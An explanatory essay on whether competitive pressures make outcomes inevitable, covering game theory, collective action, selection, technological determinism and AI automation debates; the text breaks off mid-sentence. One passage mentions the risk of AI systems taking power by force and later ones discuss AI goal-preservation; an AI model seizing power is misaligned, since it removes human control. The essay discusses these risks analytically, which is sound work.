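# Whether human agency can alter competitive dynamics that seem inevitable

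## How competition can produce outcomes that nobody wants

Competition arises when several actors pursue aims that they cannot all achieve. Competitive pressure is the penalty that an actor suffers for declining a practice that gives its rivals an advantage. Economists, biologists and scholars of international politics have long described cases in which this pressure leads a whole group to a result that none of its members wanted. Some writers go further and argue that competition will determine the long-run future whatever people want. Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) is a popular statement of this worry. Some of these writers also call on people to resist, but whether people could is disputed. A few concepts from game theory and evolutionary biology make the dispute easier to follow.

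The competitors in these arguments include optimising agents, firms and states. An optimising agent is any person or program that picks whichever action scores best by some measure. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper by Guive Assadi from the Center for the Governance of AI, uses the example of a digital mind, which runs on a computer, can easily copy itself, and might over time become better at its job and lose whatever does not help it work. A firm might be a bakery whose owner would like to close on Sundays but would lose customers to the bakery across the street. A state might prefer a world without nuclear weapons but keep its own because its rivals keep theirs. These competitors have quite different options for changing their situation. Two firms can often take a broken contract to court, for example, while two states usually have no court that can make the loser pay. Still,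 one simple model fits a surprising number of their problems.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the RAND Corporation, usually get the credit for discovering the model around 1950. Its name comes from a story the mathematician Albert Tucker told to explain it, in which a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners, held in separate cells, a lighter sentence for confessing. The model also applies to the bakeries, where each owner either "cooperates" by closing on Sunday or "defects" by opening. The table gives their payoffs, A's first, using the same values (5, 3, 1 and 0) as New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*.

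| | B closes | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| **A closes** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A opens** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B closes, A gets 3 by closing and 5 by opening. If B opens, A gets 0 by closing and 1 by opening. So A does better by opening, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore open and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had closed.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no actor can gain by changing only its own strategy. Both bakeries opening is an equilibrium because an owner who closed alone would drop from 1 to 0. It is the only equilibrium in the table. If both bakeries are closed, either owner gains 2 by opening alone, and if only one is open, the other owner gains 1 by opening too.

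The argument doesn't require either owner to be stupid or malicious, or even to know the other's payoffs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, the payoffs can represent any goals, not just self-interest, so two charities competing for the same donors might end up with an outcome neither wants.

The argument depends on the order of those four numbers and on the game being played only once. Suppose the town imposes a 3-point fine for opening on a Sunday. Opening now yields 2 against a closed rival and −2 against an open one, while closing still yields 3 and 0, so both owners close. Repeating the game can also change how people play. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, the players did not defect in every round. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented that this did not show defection to be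 irrational in a single round. He added that in a game with no fixed end, a player can sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating for good once the other defects.

### From two players to many

Most of the cases that worry people involve more than two parties. Experimenters often use a version with more players, called the public goods game. In one example, ten players each start with one unit of money, which they can keep or put into a pot. The organiser triples the pot and divides it equally among all ten players, whether or not they contributed, so each unit in the pot returns 0.3 to every player. Everyone ends with 3 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But a player who contributes gives up 1 unit and gets back only 0.3 from it, which leaves that player 0.7 worse off than keeping the unit would, however many others contribute.

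This is a collective action problem, in which each actor does best by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines the term more broadly, to include other conflicts of interest that leave every member worse off, but most arguments about competition rely on the narrower sense. A collective action problem differs from a coordination problem, in which people want the same thing and lack only information. For example, two friends who agree to meet at "the cathedral" but go to different cathedrals can solve their problem with one phone call. The ten players may already understand their situation perfectly, and a call wouldn't change the fact that each does best by not contributing.

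In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson based a theory of groups on the claim that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act on their common interest unless somebody coerces them or rewards them separately for doing their part. Many social scientists before him had taken it for granted that they would. His model case is an industry of many small firms. They all want a high price, but each gains by selling more as long as the price exceeds the cost of one more unit. As they all sell more, the price falls, and if buyers take only a little extra at the lower price, the industry's total revenue falls too. A firm that foresaw this and cut its own output would do even worse, because the price would fall just as far and it would have less to sell.

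Olson argued that a member of a large group has no reason to fear that others will stop contributing if he does, because nobody will notice his withdrawal. He also pointed out that no major state in modern history has managed to support itself on voluntary contributions, despite the pull of patriotism. But states do collect taxes, which shows that very large groups can acquire ways to make their members pay. How a group without such a device gets one is harder to explain, since the work of obtaining it is itself a contribution that each member would rather leave to others. Olson saw that firms that want a tariff have the same difficulty campaigning for it as they have trying to hold up the price.

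He made an exception for small groups, which may act voluntarily, though they usually do less than would be best for them. David Hume had noticed the same thing in the eighteenth century. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows the project will stop if he fails to do his part, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. So what rivals can do about a competition depends a good deal on how many of them there are.

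The other famous source is the biologist Garrett Hardin's article "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). Herdsmen share a pasture open to all. Each additional cow brings its owner all the income but only a small part of the damage to the grass, so each herdsman adds cows until the pasture fails. Hardin described each man as "locked into a system that compels him to increase his herd without limit". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, much of the article is a plea for coercive restrictions, in Hardin's case on having children. Such a plea makes sense only if people can impose restrictions, even though Hardin's description of the herdsmen reads like a claim that ruin is certain. The herdsmen may be able to escape the compulsion by acting together, and they would not have to give up grazing, since a pasture can support some cows without harm.

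### Selection, which needs no chooser

The owners, firms and herdsmen described so far all make choices that are bad for the group. Selection, in which whatever spreads or survives best makes up a growing share, can produce the same result even when nobody chooses anything.

The payoffs of the bakery game show how this can happen even when nobody weighs up their options. If half of a large population always cooperates and half always defects, and they meet once per generation in random pairs, cooperators at first average 1.5 points and defectors 3. If each member leaves offspring of its own type in proportion to its points, defectors make up two-thirds of the next generation and about 82 per cent of the one after that. The average payoff falls from 2.25 to about 1.9 and then to 1.5, and it continues to fall towards 1.

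That is why biologists can use the game. In *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton applied it to organisms "whether bacteria or primates". Defection does not have to win in their model, because the same pair may meet again. Cooperation through reciprocity, in which a player answers like with like, can then get started among non-cooperators, do well against many other strategies and resist invasion once established. Selection alone does not determine whether the result is bad, because which strategies spread depends on how the organisms meet.

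Whether an outcome arises from choice or selection matters largely because it affects what persuasion can achieve. In a hypothetical city, bakers never look at what their rivals do. Some open on Sundays out of habit and some stay closed. Those who open earn more and start second shops, while some of the others go out of business. Twenty years later, nearly every bakery opens on Sunday, although no baker has changed his mind. If someone then persuaded a few bakers to close on Sundays, their businesses would be the next to shrink, unless the rules or the customers changed too.

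Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers seem to have been worse nourished and more diseased than the foragers they displaced, and the writer Jared Diamond has called agriculture the worst mistake in human history. Assadi objects to the word "mistake" because nobody was in a position to decide for humanity whether to farm. He offers the account only as a plausible reading of the evidence. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he conceded that there are no memoirs from the period in which reluctant farmers explain why they took up farming.

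### Evolutionary futures

Assadi calls a larger version of this an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He sees two broad ways this could happen. Competition might settle into a stable equilibrium that lasts indefinitely, for instance because technology has stopped changing and the same practices keep succeeding. Or competition might change what the competitors value, so that even if someone later gains the power to choose, competition will already have shaped the values behind the choice. For example, digital minds might come to care about little except work.

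Assadi calls a future evolutionary if the world ends up persistently and significantly different from the one the dominant actors would have chosen if they could have decided before the competition began. The definition does not depend on how good or bad the result is, so an evolutionary future could turn out well. The timing of the choice matters because people who grow up inside a competitive order will probably approve of it, and approving of it later does not mean they chose it.

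A compromise counts as chosen, even if it leaves all parties somewhat dissatisfied, as long as the main actors would have accepted it at the start. Competition that somebody deliberately set up, under rules, does not make a future evolutionary. Firms can compete for customers and politicians for votes in a chosen future, because those contests serve a purpose that somebody intended.

The definition is still somewhat loose. It depends on what people would have chosen, whereas in his Hear This Idea interview Assadi emphasised whether anyone had the power to choose. He admitted that the two can differ, since an undirected process might by luck produce what everybody would have chosen. Choosing a future also requires knowledge of what present actions will lead to over very long periods, which people do not have and may never have, but Assadi sets that obstacle aside. And because his benchmark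 is the dominant actors, a future that a few powerful governments agreed on without everyone else's consent would count as one that humanity chose. Assadi is not forecasting an evolutionary future. He thinks that a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a condition in which defence takes far fewer resources than attack could each prevent one.

### What one actor can change and what a group can change

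In an equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing its behavior alone. Many arguments that an outcome is inevitable are mistaken because they overlook the word "alone". Even if no bakery would gain by closing alone, the bakeries may still be able to close if they act together.

In the ten-player game, a lone contributor loses 0.7. If four players contribute, they get 1.2 each, more than the 1 they would have had if nobody contributed, while the six who contribute nothing get 2.2 each. So a group can sometimes benefit from cooperating even when others don't join. But each of the four can gain by dropping out. If one does so while the other three keep contributing, she gets 1.9 and they get 0.9 each, less than they started with.

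Suppose each of the four pays in only if the other three do. Anyone who drops out ends the arrangement and is left with 1, so nobody gains by dropping out. Each person's contribution is now decisive, as it was for Hume's two neighbours. A vote can work the same way. If 25 people favour a proposal that needs 13 votes to pass, a supporter's vote is decisive when exactly 12 of the other 24 vote. In both cases, people must be able to see what the others are doing. A voter who has no idea how many others will turn out is in the same position as one of the thousand people with the meadow, and thinks the proposal will either fail even with her vote or pass without it.

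Whether a situation is a collective action problem also depends on who belongs to the group. Climate change is one among nations that persist over time, because every nation ends up worse off than if all had cut emissions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it may not be one among people now alive, because those who are old and rich will pass most of the harm to the poor and to people not yet born. They could act together but have no self-interested reason to. Competitors whose rivalry mainly harms outsiders are in a similar position, so it may be a mistake to hope for an agreement among them.

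When someone calls the outcome of a competition inevitable, then, we should ask whether it will happen whatever anyone does and, if not, who could change it: a single competitor, a group of competitors acting together, or an outsider with the power to change what the competition rewards.

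## Stating an inevitability claim so that it can be tested

People who call an outcome inevitable usually leave out most of the details needed to check the claim. Someone who says "every bakery in town will end up opening on Sundays" hasn't said by when, or whether a bakery that opens for two hours before Christmas counts. They also haven't said whose choices they are holding fixed, and whether those include the choices of a town council that could impose a fine. Nor have they said how likely the outcome is, since "inevitable" might mean 99 per cent to one speaker and 80 per cent to another.

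A missing date is the worst of these gaps because no observation can then count against the claim. Its defender can always say that the outcome will come later. The question about choices is the easiest to overlook, and different answers to it produce four different claims.

### Four claims behind one word

| Claim | For the bakeries | What would count against it | What it implies for action |
|---|---|---|---|
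| Unconditional: it happens whatever anyone does | No fine, law or agreement would keep them closed | A workable course of action that would prevent it | Prepare for it, since trying to prevent it is wasted effort |
| Forecast: it happens given what people will predictably choose | The council could impose a fine but won't | The date passes and it has not happened | Try to change what people choose, or prepare |
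| Lone-actor: no single actor can prevent it | An owner who closes alone only loses customers | One actor who could stop it alone | Look for partners before making sacrifices |
| Coordination: it happens unless actors coordinate | They all open unless they make a pact | It fails to happen although nobody coordinated | Work on coordination, if coordination would be enough |

An unconditional claim is that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does, as a solar eclipse will. Few social outcomes are like that, because they consist of things people do. If the unconditional claim is true, the other three claims are true as well, but none of them implies it. In the ten-player game, for example, the players could fill the pot together even though none of them could fill it alone.

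Taken literally, the coordination claim "they will all open unless they make a pact" describes only what happens without a pact. Speakers usually also mean that a pact would work, which they need to show separately.

People may be able to make an outcome much less likely even when a forecast says it is nearly certain. Suppose rivals have a 10 per cent chance of reaching an agreement, and the bad outcome has a 20 per cent chance with an agreement and a 98 per cent chance without one. The overall chance of the bad outcome is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.98, or about 90 per cent. Raising the chance of an agreement to 40 per cent would reduce that to about 67 per cent. A listener would therefore be wrong to conclude from the 90 per cent forecast that nothing can be done, even though the forecast itself was not wrong.

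### The Mechanize essay

In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil make a bold inevitability claim. They argue that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now", and that bans can only delay this. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

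Part of their evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937, apparently within about a month of each other. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day, 14 February 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that such coincidences were normal in science, and that discoveries made by only one person were the ones that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues add the example of the language model GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia that enough computing power to train such a model existed only from about 2020.

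Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés arrived in the Americas in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples had irrigation, street grids around central plazas, the number zero, currency, a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and professional armies. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and compare this to the camera-like eyes that vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses evolved separately.

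Simultaneous invention is good evidence for a lone-actor claim. If Bell had never filed, Gray would still have had a telephone to patent, so no single inventor could have kept the telephone from the world. Simultaneous invention is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if whole societies had chosen differently. Hall and Héroult worked independently, but both lived in industrial economies that rewarded inventors, and both had access to much the same chemistry. Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out anything that could have been invented but wasn't.

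The Aztecs and the Spanish were independent of each other, so comparing them gives better evidence. But the shared features are broad, and Barnett and colleagues picked them because they were shared. Cortés took the Aztec capital within about two years of arriving, helped by local allies, smallpox, and steel weapons and ships that the Aztecs lacked. Two peoples with "roughly the same technologies" can therefore still differ in ways that matter enormously to them.

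Barnett and colleagues then argue that because a machine can in principle do any task, AI can raise productivity almost everywhere, and a nation that declines to use it will quickly fall far behind. They accept that AI will at first assist workers, but expect systems that replace workers to outcompete those that assist them in the long run. For example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They think the same holds for virtually every job.

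This step needs premises that the history of invention does not supply. The robots have to be cheap and reliable enough to outcompete a person using a vacuum cleaner, and a claim that they can be "in principle" does not establish when they will be. The penalty for refusing AI altogether also differs from the penalty for stopping short of full automation. A nation could use AI in most of its economy and reserve some jobs for people. Whether it would then fall behind depends on how much reserving those jobs would cost its economy, which Barnett and colleagues do not estimate.

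They also move between the four claims. "Regardless of what choices we make now" is unconditional, but the remark about a nation that falls behind describes a single nation declining a technology while others adopt it. They also write that their only real choice is to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. This is a lone-actor claim, and it is probably true of a small start-up, but it does not support the unconditional claim, because people acting together may be able to stop what one company cannot. They give neither a date nor a probability, and they concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use.

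### Replies about order, timing and control

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025) answers the essay section by section. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve one person, so both sides of this exchange have a product to defend. He starts with the wheel, which people in Mesoamerica put on children's toys but did not use for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago doubts that, because people can push carts themselves, and the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. He also mentions an astronomical computer that Greeks built in the second century BC, which nobody matched in complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD, and Roman concrete, which people lost the ability to make for nearly two millennia.

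These cases count against the idea that invention and use follow quickly once the prerequisites exist. They are weaker evidence against a claim about the very long run, because Mexico did eventually get wheeled vehicles. Drago expects this reply and calls it unfalsifiable. He also objects that Barnett and colleagues narrow their thesis from technologies in general to those that offer quick, overwhelming advantages. If people hold back a technology, a defender of the narrower thesis can say that its advantage must have been too small or too slow, which is close to what Barnett and colleagues say about human cloning.

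The narrowing would be harmless if they had settled beforehand which technologies have such an advantage. They name one, AI that replaces workers, so they would only need to add a date and a measure of "replaces". Barnett was more exact in a 2025 article, quoted by Drago, which put the chance that human wages will crash below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. That claim includes an outcome, two dates and two probabilities, but not the policies he assumed.

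Drago's other examples show people steering technology. Governments and investors paid for renewable energy long before it could compete on price, and the United States reached the moon, in his estimate, generations ahead of its existing capabilities. He adds that AI arrived early because of particular decisions: Google published its paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return. These examples show that people can change the order and timing of inventions, but not that they can do without a technology that gives its owners a large advantage. The moon landing was also a product of superpower rivalry.

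Barnett and colleagues allow that societies can restrict a technology that has a good substitute, as they did with nuclear power. But the energy case shows that whether a technology has a good substitute depends partly on what people invest in. Fossil fuels had none for a long time, until people paid to develop one. Drago hopes AI tools that assist workers could become such a substitute for full automation, but admits he cannot guarantee it.

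*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who accepts much of technological determinism, takes up the image of the stream. Water tends to run downhill, but some remains in lakes, clouds and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. The Amish have kept their way of life despite modern incentives to give it up. They are a doubtful guide to what states can do, however, because they live inside a larger country that defends them. The image is more useful as a reminder that a delay lasting centuries is the same as prevention for everyone who lives through it.

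In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit questions what Barnett and colleagues hold fixed. He grants that humanity is not a very coordinated agent now, but argues that this could change, and that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose among possible technologies. This is a sound objection to an unconditional claim of inevitability, but rebutting a forecast would require evidence that coordination will improve soon enough. Kulveit himself describes the situation as a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build technology that makes human labour worthless.

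### Dafoe's typology and mechanism

Scholars have argued about technological determinism for decades, mostly using the term to criticize other people's views. In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe treated it as a set of related claims that people can hold to different degrees. Some are about technology's autonomy, or how far it develops outside anyone's control, and others are about how far it shapes society.

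A person can accept one claim and doubt the other. *Human agency at stake*, a post by senyakk, argues that humanity will inevitably automate its work but that people can still decide who benefits. *Water Above the Ocean* puts more weight on social shaping. It argues that crops help to explain how societies organise themselves, since rice needs irrigation that a large group has to manage, while wheat suits family farms. It also argues that people can slow and redirect what is coming. Barnett and colleagues hold strong versions of both claims. They think that certain machines and certain social structures must appear at given stages of development.

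The usual opponents of determinism are social constructivists, who explain technologies by the interests and decisions of the people who make and use them. Dafoe argued that both sides can be right under different scope conditions, the conditions under which a theory applies. The most prominent of these is the scale of analysis. A historian who follows one company for a year will find engineers arguing and managers making choices, while one who compares continents over several thousand years will find farming, writing and states appearing repeatedly. Both findings are sound, but patterns seen over thousands of years don't justify conclusions about next year.

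Dafoe also proposed a mechanism, which he calls military-economic adaptationism. In a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he explained it as a reply to the old remark that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody to do anything. Dafoe's reply was that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology at first. Once one group uses it to gain an advantage, pressure from that group eventually reaches the others, which must adopt the practice or lose their resources to the group that has it.

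This is the process by which Sunday bakeries took over the hypothetical city, except that the rivals here also have armies. Exceptions are likely where any of three conditions fails. The rivals must be in contact, and no neighbour with wheeled carts threatened the Aztecs before 1519. The advantage must be large and arrive before circumstances change. The rivals must also be unable to agree to remove the penalty for declining to adopt the practice. Even where these conditions hold, competition can select only for what affects wealth or military strength, so it may force every country to have railways while leaving each free, within limits, to decide who owns them and what to charge for a ticket.

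So even if Dafoe is entirely right about the mechanism, it supports a coordination claim, or a forecast for a world in which states go on competing much as they do now, but not the claim that the outcome will occur whatever anyone does. Dafoe does not seem to think it does, since he describes his own work on AI as a search for ways to avoid its risks.

### From invention to use

Even if the historical evidence convinced everyone that somebody will one day invent a machine that can do any job, we would still not know when people would use it. Cornelius Drebbel built the first navigable submarine in 1620, but nobody took such a vessel into combat for more than 150 years. *Human agency at stake* explains that the industry of the time could not give it proper propulsion or keep a crew alive for long. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed far less there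 than in Europe, partly because it was less useful for printing thousands of characters than for printing an alphabet. senyakk takes both cases to show that a useful technology eventually prevails. They also show that this can take centuries, and that the same device can have very different effects in two places.

We also wouldn't know who would have the machine first. Simultaneous invention shows that somebody would have patented a telephone in the 1870s, but not that Bell would get the patent instead of Gray. That hardly mattered to telephone users, but if a technology gives its first owner power over others, who gets it first could matter more than anything else about it.

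An inevitable outcome can also take different forms. *Water Above the Ocean* gives the example of Britain, which the writer thinks was bound to lose the United States, Canada, Australia and India eventually because it was too small to administer an empire of that size. The Americans broke away quickly, Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, and India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. A forecaster could have correctly predicted independence for all four without predicting these differences, which were most of what their inhabitants cared about.

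A commenter on Kulveit's post makes the same point about speed with the example of a driver, who can stop a car by braking gently or by hitting a wall. Another argues that a delay of even one generation in building an AI far more capable than people could change the result, because people would know more about how to build it properly. In a reply to Kulveit, Barnett says he expects faster AI development to bring medical advances that could save billions of lives, and does not think a pause would meaningfully reduce the risk that AI systems take power by force. His argument is about whether a delay would be worthwhile, and it makes sense only if people can cause one.

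### How these arguments go wrong

The most common error is to infer "this will happen whatever anyone does" from "no single actor can prevent this". The error is easy to make because the two situations look the same to a participant who considers only what he could do alone. An engineer who turns down a job at an automation company and then sees somebody else take it learns that he was replaceable, but not what would happen if a government closed the company and its competitors.

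Other mistakes come from leaving the outcome vague. A writer may defend a modest claim, such as that people will build very capable AI at some point, and then draw conclusions that need a much stronger one, such as that AI will automate every job within a working lifetime. This is easier to do when the claim has no date, or when the writer decides only afterwards which technologies had a decisive advantage.

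Critics make the opposite mistakes. If people have delayed even one technology, the claim that nobody can delay any technology is false, but that does not show that anyone will delay this one. Likewise, proving that an agreement would work does not show that rivals are likely to reach it. Both points can be true even if the supposedly inevitable outcome is 90 per cent likely.

These confusions also matter in public debate. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism, and that some have studied how people come to believe certain technologies are unavoidable. If voters mistake a lone-actor claim for an unconditional one, they will discuss only how to adapt to the technology, even though a law might have changed it.

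### Rewriting "the race cannot be stopped"

People often say that the race to build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time, is inevitable. To test this claim, we first need to specify an outcome and a date. Here, "the race continues" means that on 31 December 2030 at least two rival developers are training new frontier models as fast as their money and equipment allow. The date and the percentages below are only examples.

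1. Whatever policy governments and developers carry out, including a joint ban with inspections, the chance that the race continues is at least 95 per cent. A workable plan that would bring the chance well below that refutes this statement. A race that is still going in 2030 does not confirm it, because perhaps nobody tried the plan.

2. Allowing for the laws, campaigns and agreements that people will probably attempt, the chance that the race continues is 90 per cent. If the race has ended by the date, that counts against the forecast. One miss cannot refute a forecast of 90 per cent, so it also helps to check how often the same forecaster's other 90 per cent predictions came true.

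3. If any one developer or government stopped and the others carried on as expected, the chance that the race continues would still be at least 90 per cent. Useful evidence includes what rivals do when one developer pauses, and whether a single company or country controls something that all the others need, such as the machines for making advanced chips.

4. Without an agreement that binds all the leading developers, the chance that the race continues is at least 95 per cent, and with one that somebody enforces it is below 20 per cent. Each half needs its own evidence. A race that died down because investors lost interest would count against the first figure, and developers who went on racing in secret under inspection would count against the second.

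## Testing the claim that selection decides the long run

Whether a race continues until 2030 depends on what particular governments and companies decide. Nobody can predict such decisions a thousand years ahead, so claims about the very long run usually rest on selection. According to this argument, whatever most people choose, those whose choices help them multiply will eventually make up nearly all of the population. An agreement to hold back would then make little difference, because the descendants of those who ignored it would eventually outnumber everyone else.

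### The argument in four steps

The argument has four steps: variation, inheritance, unequal growth and displacement. Competitors differ in some trait, such as how many children they have or how much of their income they reinvest. Their successors, whether children, copies or imitators, tend to have the same trait. Competitors with one version of the trait multiply faster than the rest. Because land, customers and energy are limited, the faster-growing type takes over what the slower one had.

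The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), mentions the Hutterites, a Christian sect that rejects birth control and regards large families as a blessing. In a 1953 study, Hutterite women had nine children on average. If those children keep their parents' faith, the sect will grow much faster than its neighbours without converting or fighting anyone.

The argument does not require genes. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin listed variation, inheritance and unequal growth as the conditions for natural selection, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies them to ideas and products. The paper uses "retention" instead of "inheritance" because a web browser has later versions and imitators rather than offspring. Google's Chrome won users with features such as tabs and pop-up blocking, while Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost them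 because it was slow and broke many pages. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022, and its newer browser runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection do not include displacement. One type can grow faster than another for centuries without taking anything from it, if there is room for both. Anyone who predicts displacement must therefore show that the room will run out or that the slower-growing type will be unable to keep what it has.

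### How a small advantage adds up

A simple formula describes unequal growth. Let p be the faster type's share of the population, so that p/(1−p), its odds, compares its numbers with everyone else's. If the faster type grows at rate a and the others at rate b, both compounding continuously, their numbers grow by factors of e^a and e^b in each period. The odds then grow by a factor of e^(a−b). Writing s for the growth advantage a − b and taking logarithms gives the log-odds after t periods:

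ln(pₜ/(1−pₜ)) = ln(p₀/(1−p₀)) + s × t

So the log-odds rise by s in each period. A type that makes up one in a million of the population has log-odds of about −13.8, and a type that makes up half has log-odds of 0. With an advantage of 1 per cent a year, a type takes about 1,380 years (13.8/0.01) to grow from one in a million to half the population. With an advantage of 10 per cent, it takes about 138 years.

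Starting out rare does little to stop a type from spreading. A type that began at one in a billion would need only about 690 more years at 1 per cent. Faster reproduction makes a much bigger difference. Bostrom thinks the population of uploads, which are minds copied from a brain into a computer, could double within days. If one type of upload doubled every ten days while everyone else's numbers stayed constant, it would go from one in a million to half in about 200 days.

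All of these figures assume that s stays the same. If a type has a 1 per cent advantage for 500 years and then a 1 per cent disadvantage for 500 years, it ends up where it began. The advantage can also depend on how common the type is. In the population of cooperators and defectors described earlier, each defector left twice as many offspring as a cooperator in the first generation and about 2.3 times as many in the second, because cooperators had fewer of their own kind to meet. A parasite's advantage, by contrast, may shrink to nothing as parasites become more common, long before they take over. The essayist Brian Tomasik points out in *The Future of Darwinism* (2013) that not every organism can be a parasite, because there are only so many hosts.

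A type can also lose share while growing in number. Suppose the common type grows by 1 per cent a year and the rare one by 2 per cent. After 1,380 years the common type has dropped from nearly the whole population to half of it, but it has a million times as many members as before. One planet could not sustain that growth for long, and the formula does not cover what happens when space runs out.

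### Farming as the historical case

The spread of farming, described earlier, fits all four steps. Foragers and farmers each raised their children in their own way of life, and farming communities outgrew and eventually displaced foraging ones.

The advantage need not have been large. If farmers had taken 5,000 years to go from one in a million people to half, the ratio of farmers to everyone else would have grown by less than 0.3 per cent a year, too slowly for any villager to notice. The dates are only illustrative, and the growth rate reflects foragers taking up farming as well as births and deaths.

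Not everyone accepts farming as an example. Artir, who writes the blog Nintil, blames ignorance, arguing that people who understood diet could have farmed and eaten well, and could have stopped fighting each other. That may be right about diet, but if only one group had stopped fighting, it would have risked losing its land. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, points out that foragers never died out completely and that farming turned out well in the end. Both points are true, and they count against the idea that selection ruins everything permanently. But if the bad period lasted a few thousand years, a hundred or more generations spent their whole lives in it.

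Farming was not the final outcome either, because the industrial revolution transformed farming societies. Anyone who says that selection will decide the long run needs a reason to think that some later outcome will be final. Assadi's reason is that technology may one day stop changing. At present it changes so fast that a practice suited to one level of technology has no time to spread everywhere before the level changes. If technology stopped changing, even tiny advantages would have time to add up.

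### What selection might leave behind

Bostrom describes two ways in which uploads could lose what makes life worth living. In the first, they start buying mental work from specialists. An upload has little reason to know arithmetic if it can rent an arithmetic module when it does its accounts, and it might go on to rent language and even decisions about its own life. Some uploads would rather do these things themselves, but they would be less efficient and fall behind. The result could be a rich and complicated society in which nobody is conscious.

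In the second scenario, the minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy jokes, games, music and friendship because enjoying them helped their ancestors, but such enjoyment may not help an upload whose job is to make tiny improvements in some measure of output.

Bostrom thinks that present-day people are a poor guide to what selection favours, because human preferences evolved under different conditions and have not yet adapted to current ones. A man who wanted as many children as possible would spend his time donating to sperm banks, and hardly any men do. If technology and social life stayed as they are for long enough, people would probably evolve a stronger desire for children or a dislike of birth control.

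Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive as ways of showing off, like the peacock's tail, which is useless except as proof that its owner can survive with such a burden. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying themselves. They could also prove their abilities with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them, much as a bank today judges a customer by financial statements rather than by an expensive watch. An extravagant display may also have no value to anyone else, as when the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth while their chiefs competed for prestige.

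He does not predict either scenario. He allows that mental modules might work well only alongside others tailored to them, in which case something like a human mind could remain the most efficient arrangement. He says we have no strong reason to think either that the dystopian course is the default or that it is not. He argues that if selection does lead that way, people can avoid it only by taking control of evolution, which he thinks would require a single highest authority, such as a world government.

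The economist Robin Hanson extended the argument to space in 1998. In Assadi's account, settlers who use all their resources to make more settlers and claim more territory outcompete those who use some for anything else. Space would not provide enough room for everybody either, because, as Bostrom notes, even people who spread out at the speed of light would gain resources much more slowly than an unchecked population can grow. But the argument is strongest at the frontier, where land goes to whoever arrives first. Slower settlers behind it would lose their homes only if somebody could take them.

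### Why the present may be unusual

Hanson argued in 2009 that many people have free time despite competition because they live in a rare period of plenty, which he calls the "dream time". Assadi explains that income per person is now far above subsistence and still rising. But if there is any limit to the wealth people can get from a fixed stock of resources, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then push it back down to subsistence. Bostrom agrees that the economy has outgrown the population only because people want few children and take a long time to raise them, and uploads might lack both limitations.

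Nintil replies that fertility in rich countries is below two children per woman, but that is an average, and selection works on the differences between families. A better objection concerns inheritance. A Hutterite couple with nine children adds to the sect only if more than two of them stay. Perfect inheritance would also weaken the argument. Assadi thinks that advanced AI systems might copy their goals without error and restore an earlier version after any drift. If every system in charge did so, selection would have no new variants to work on. Bostrom agrees that copying errors could become negligible, but he expects learning and new combinations of mental modules to produce variants anyway.

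Alexander (2014) built on Hanson's idea in *Meditations on Moloch*, named after the ancient god of child sacrifice by way of Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. From 14 examples of people trapped in situations they dislike, he concluded that when competitors can gain by sacrificing something else they value, those who do so prosper and the others disappear, until nobody has anything left to sacrifice. Nintil quotes this rule in full.

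Alexander thinks that four restraints hold this process back for now, and that better technology will weaken them:

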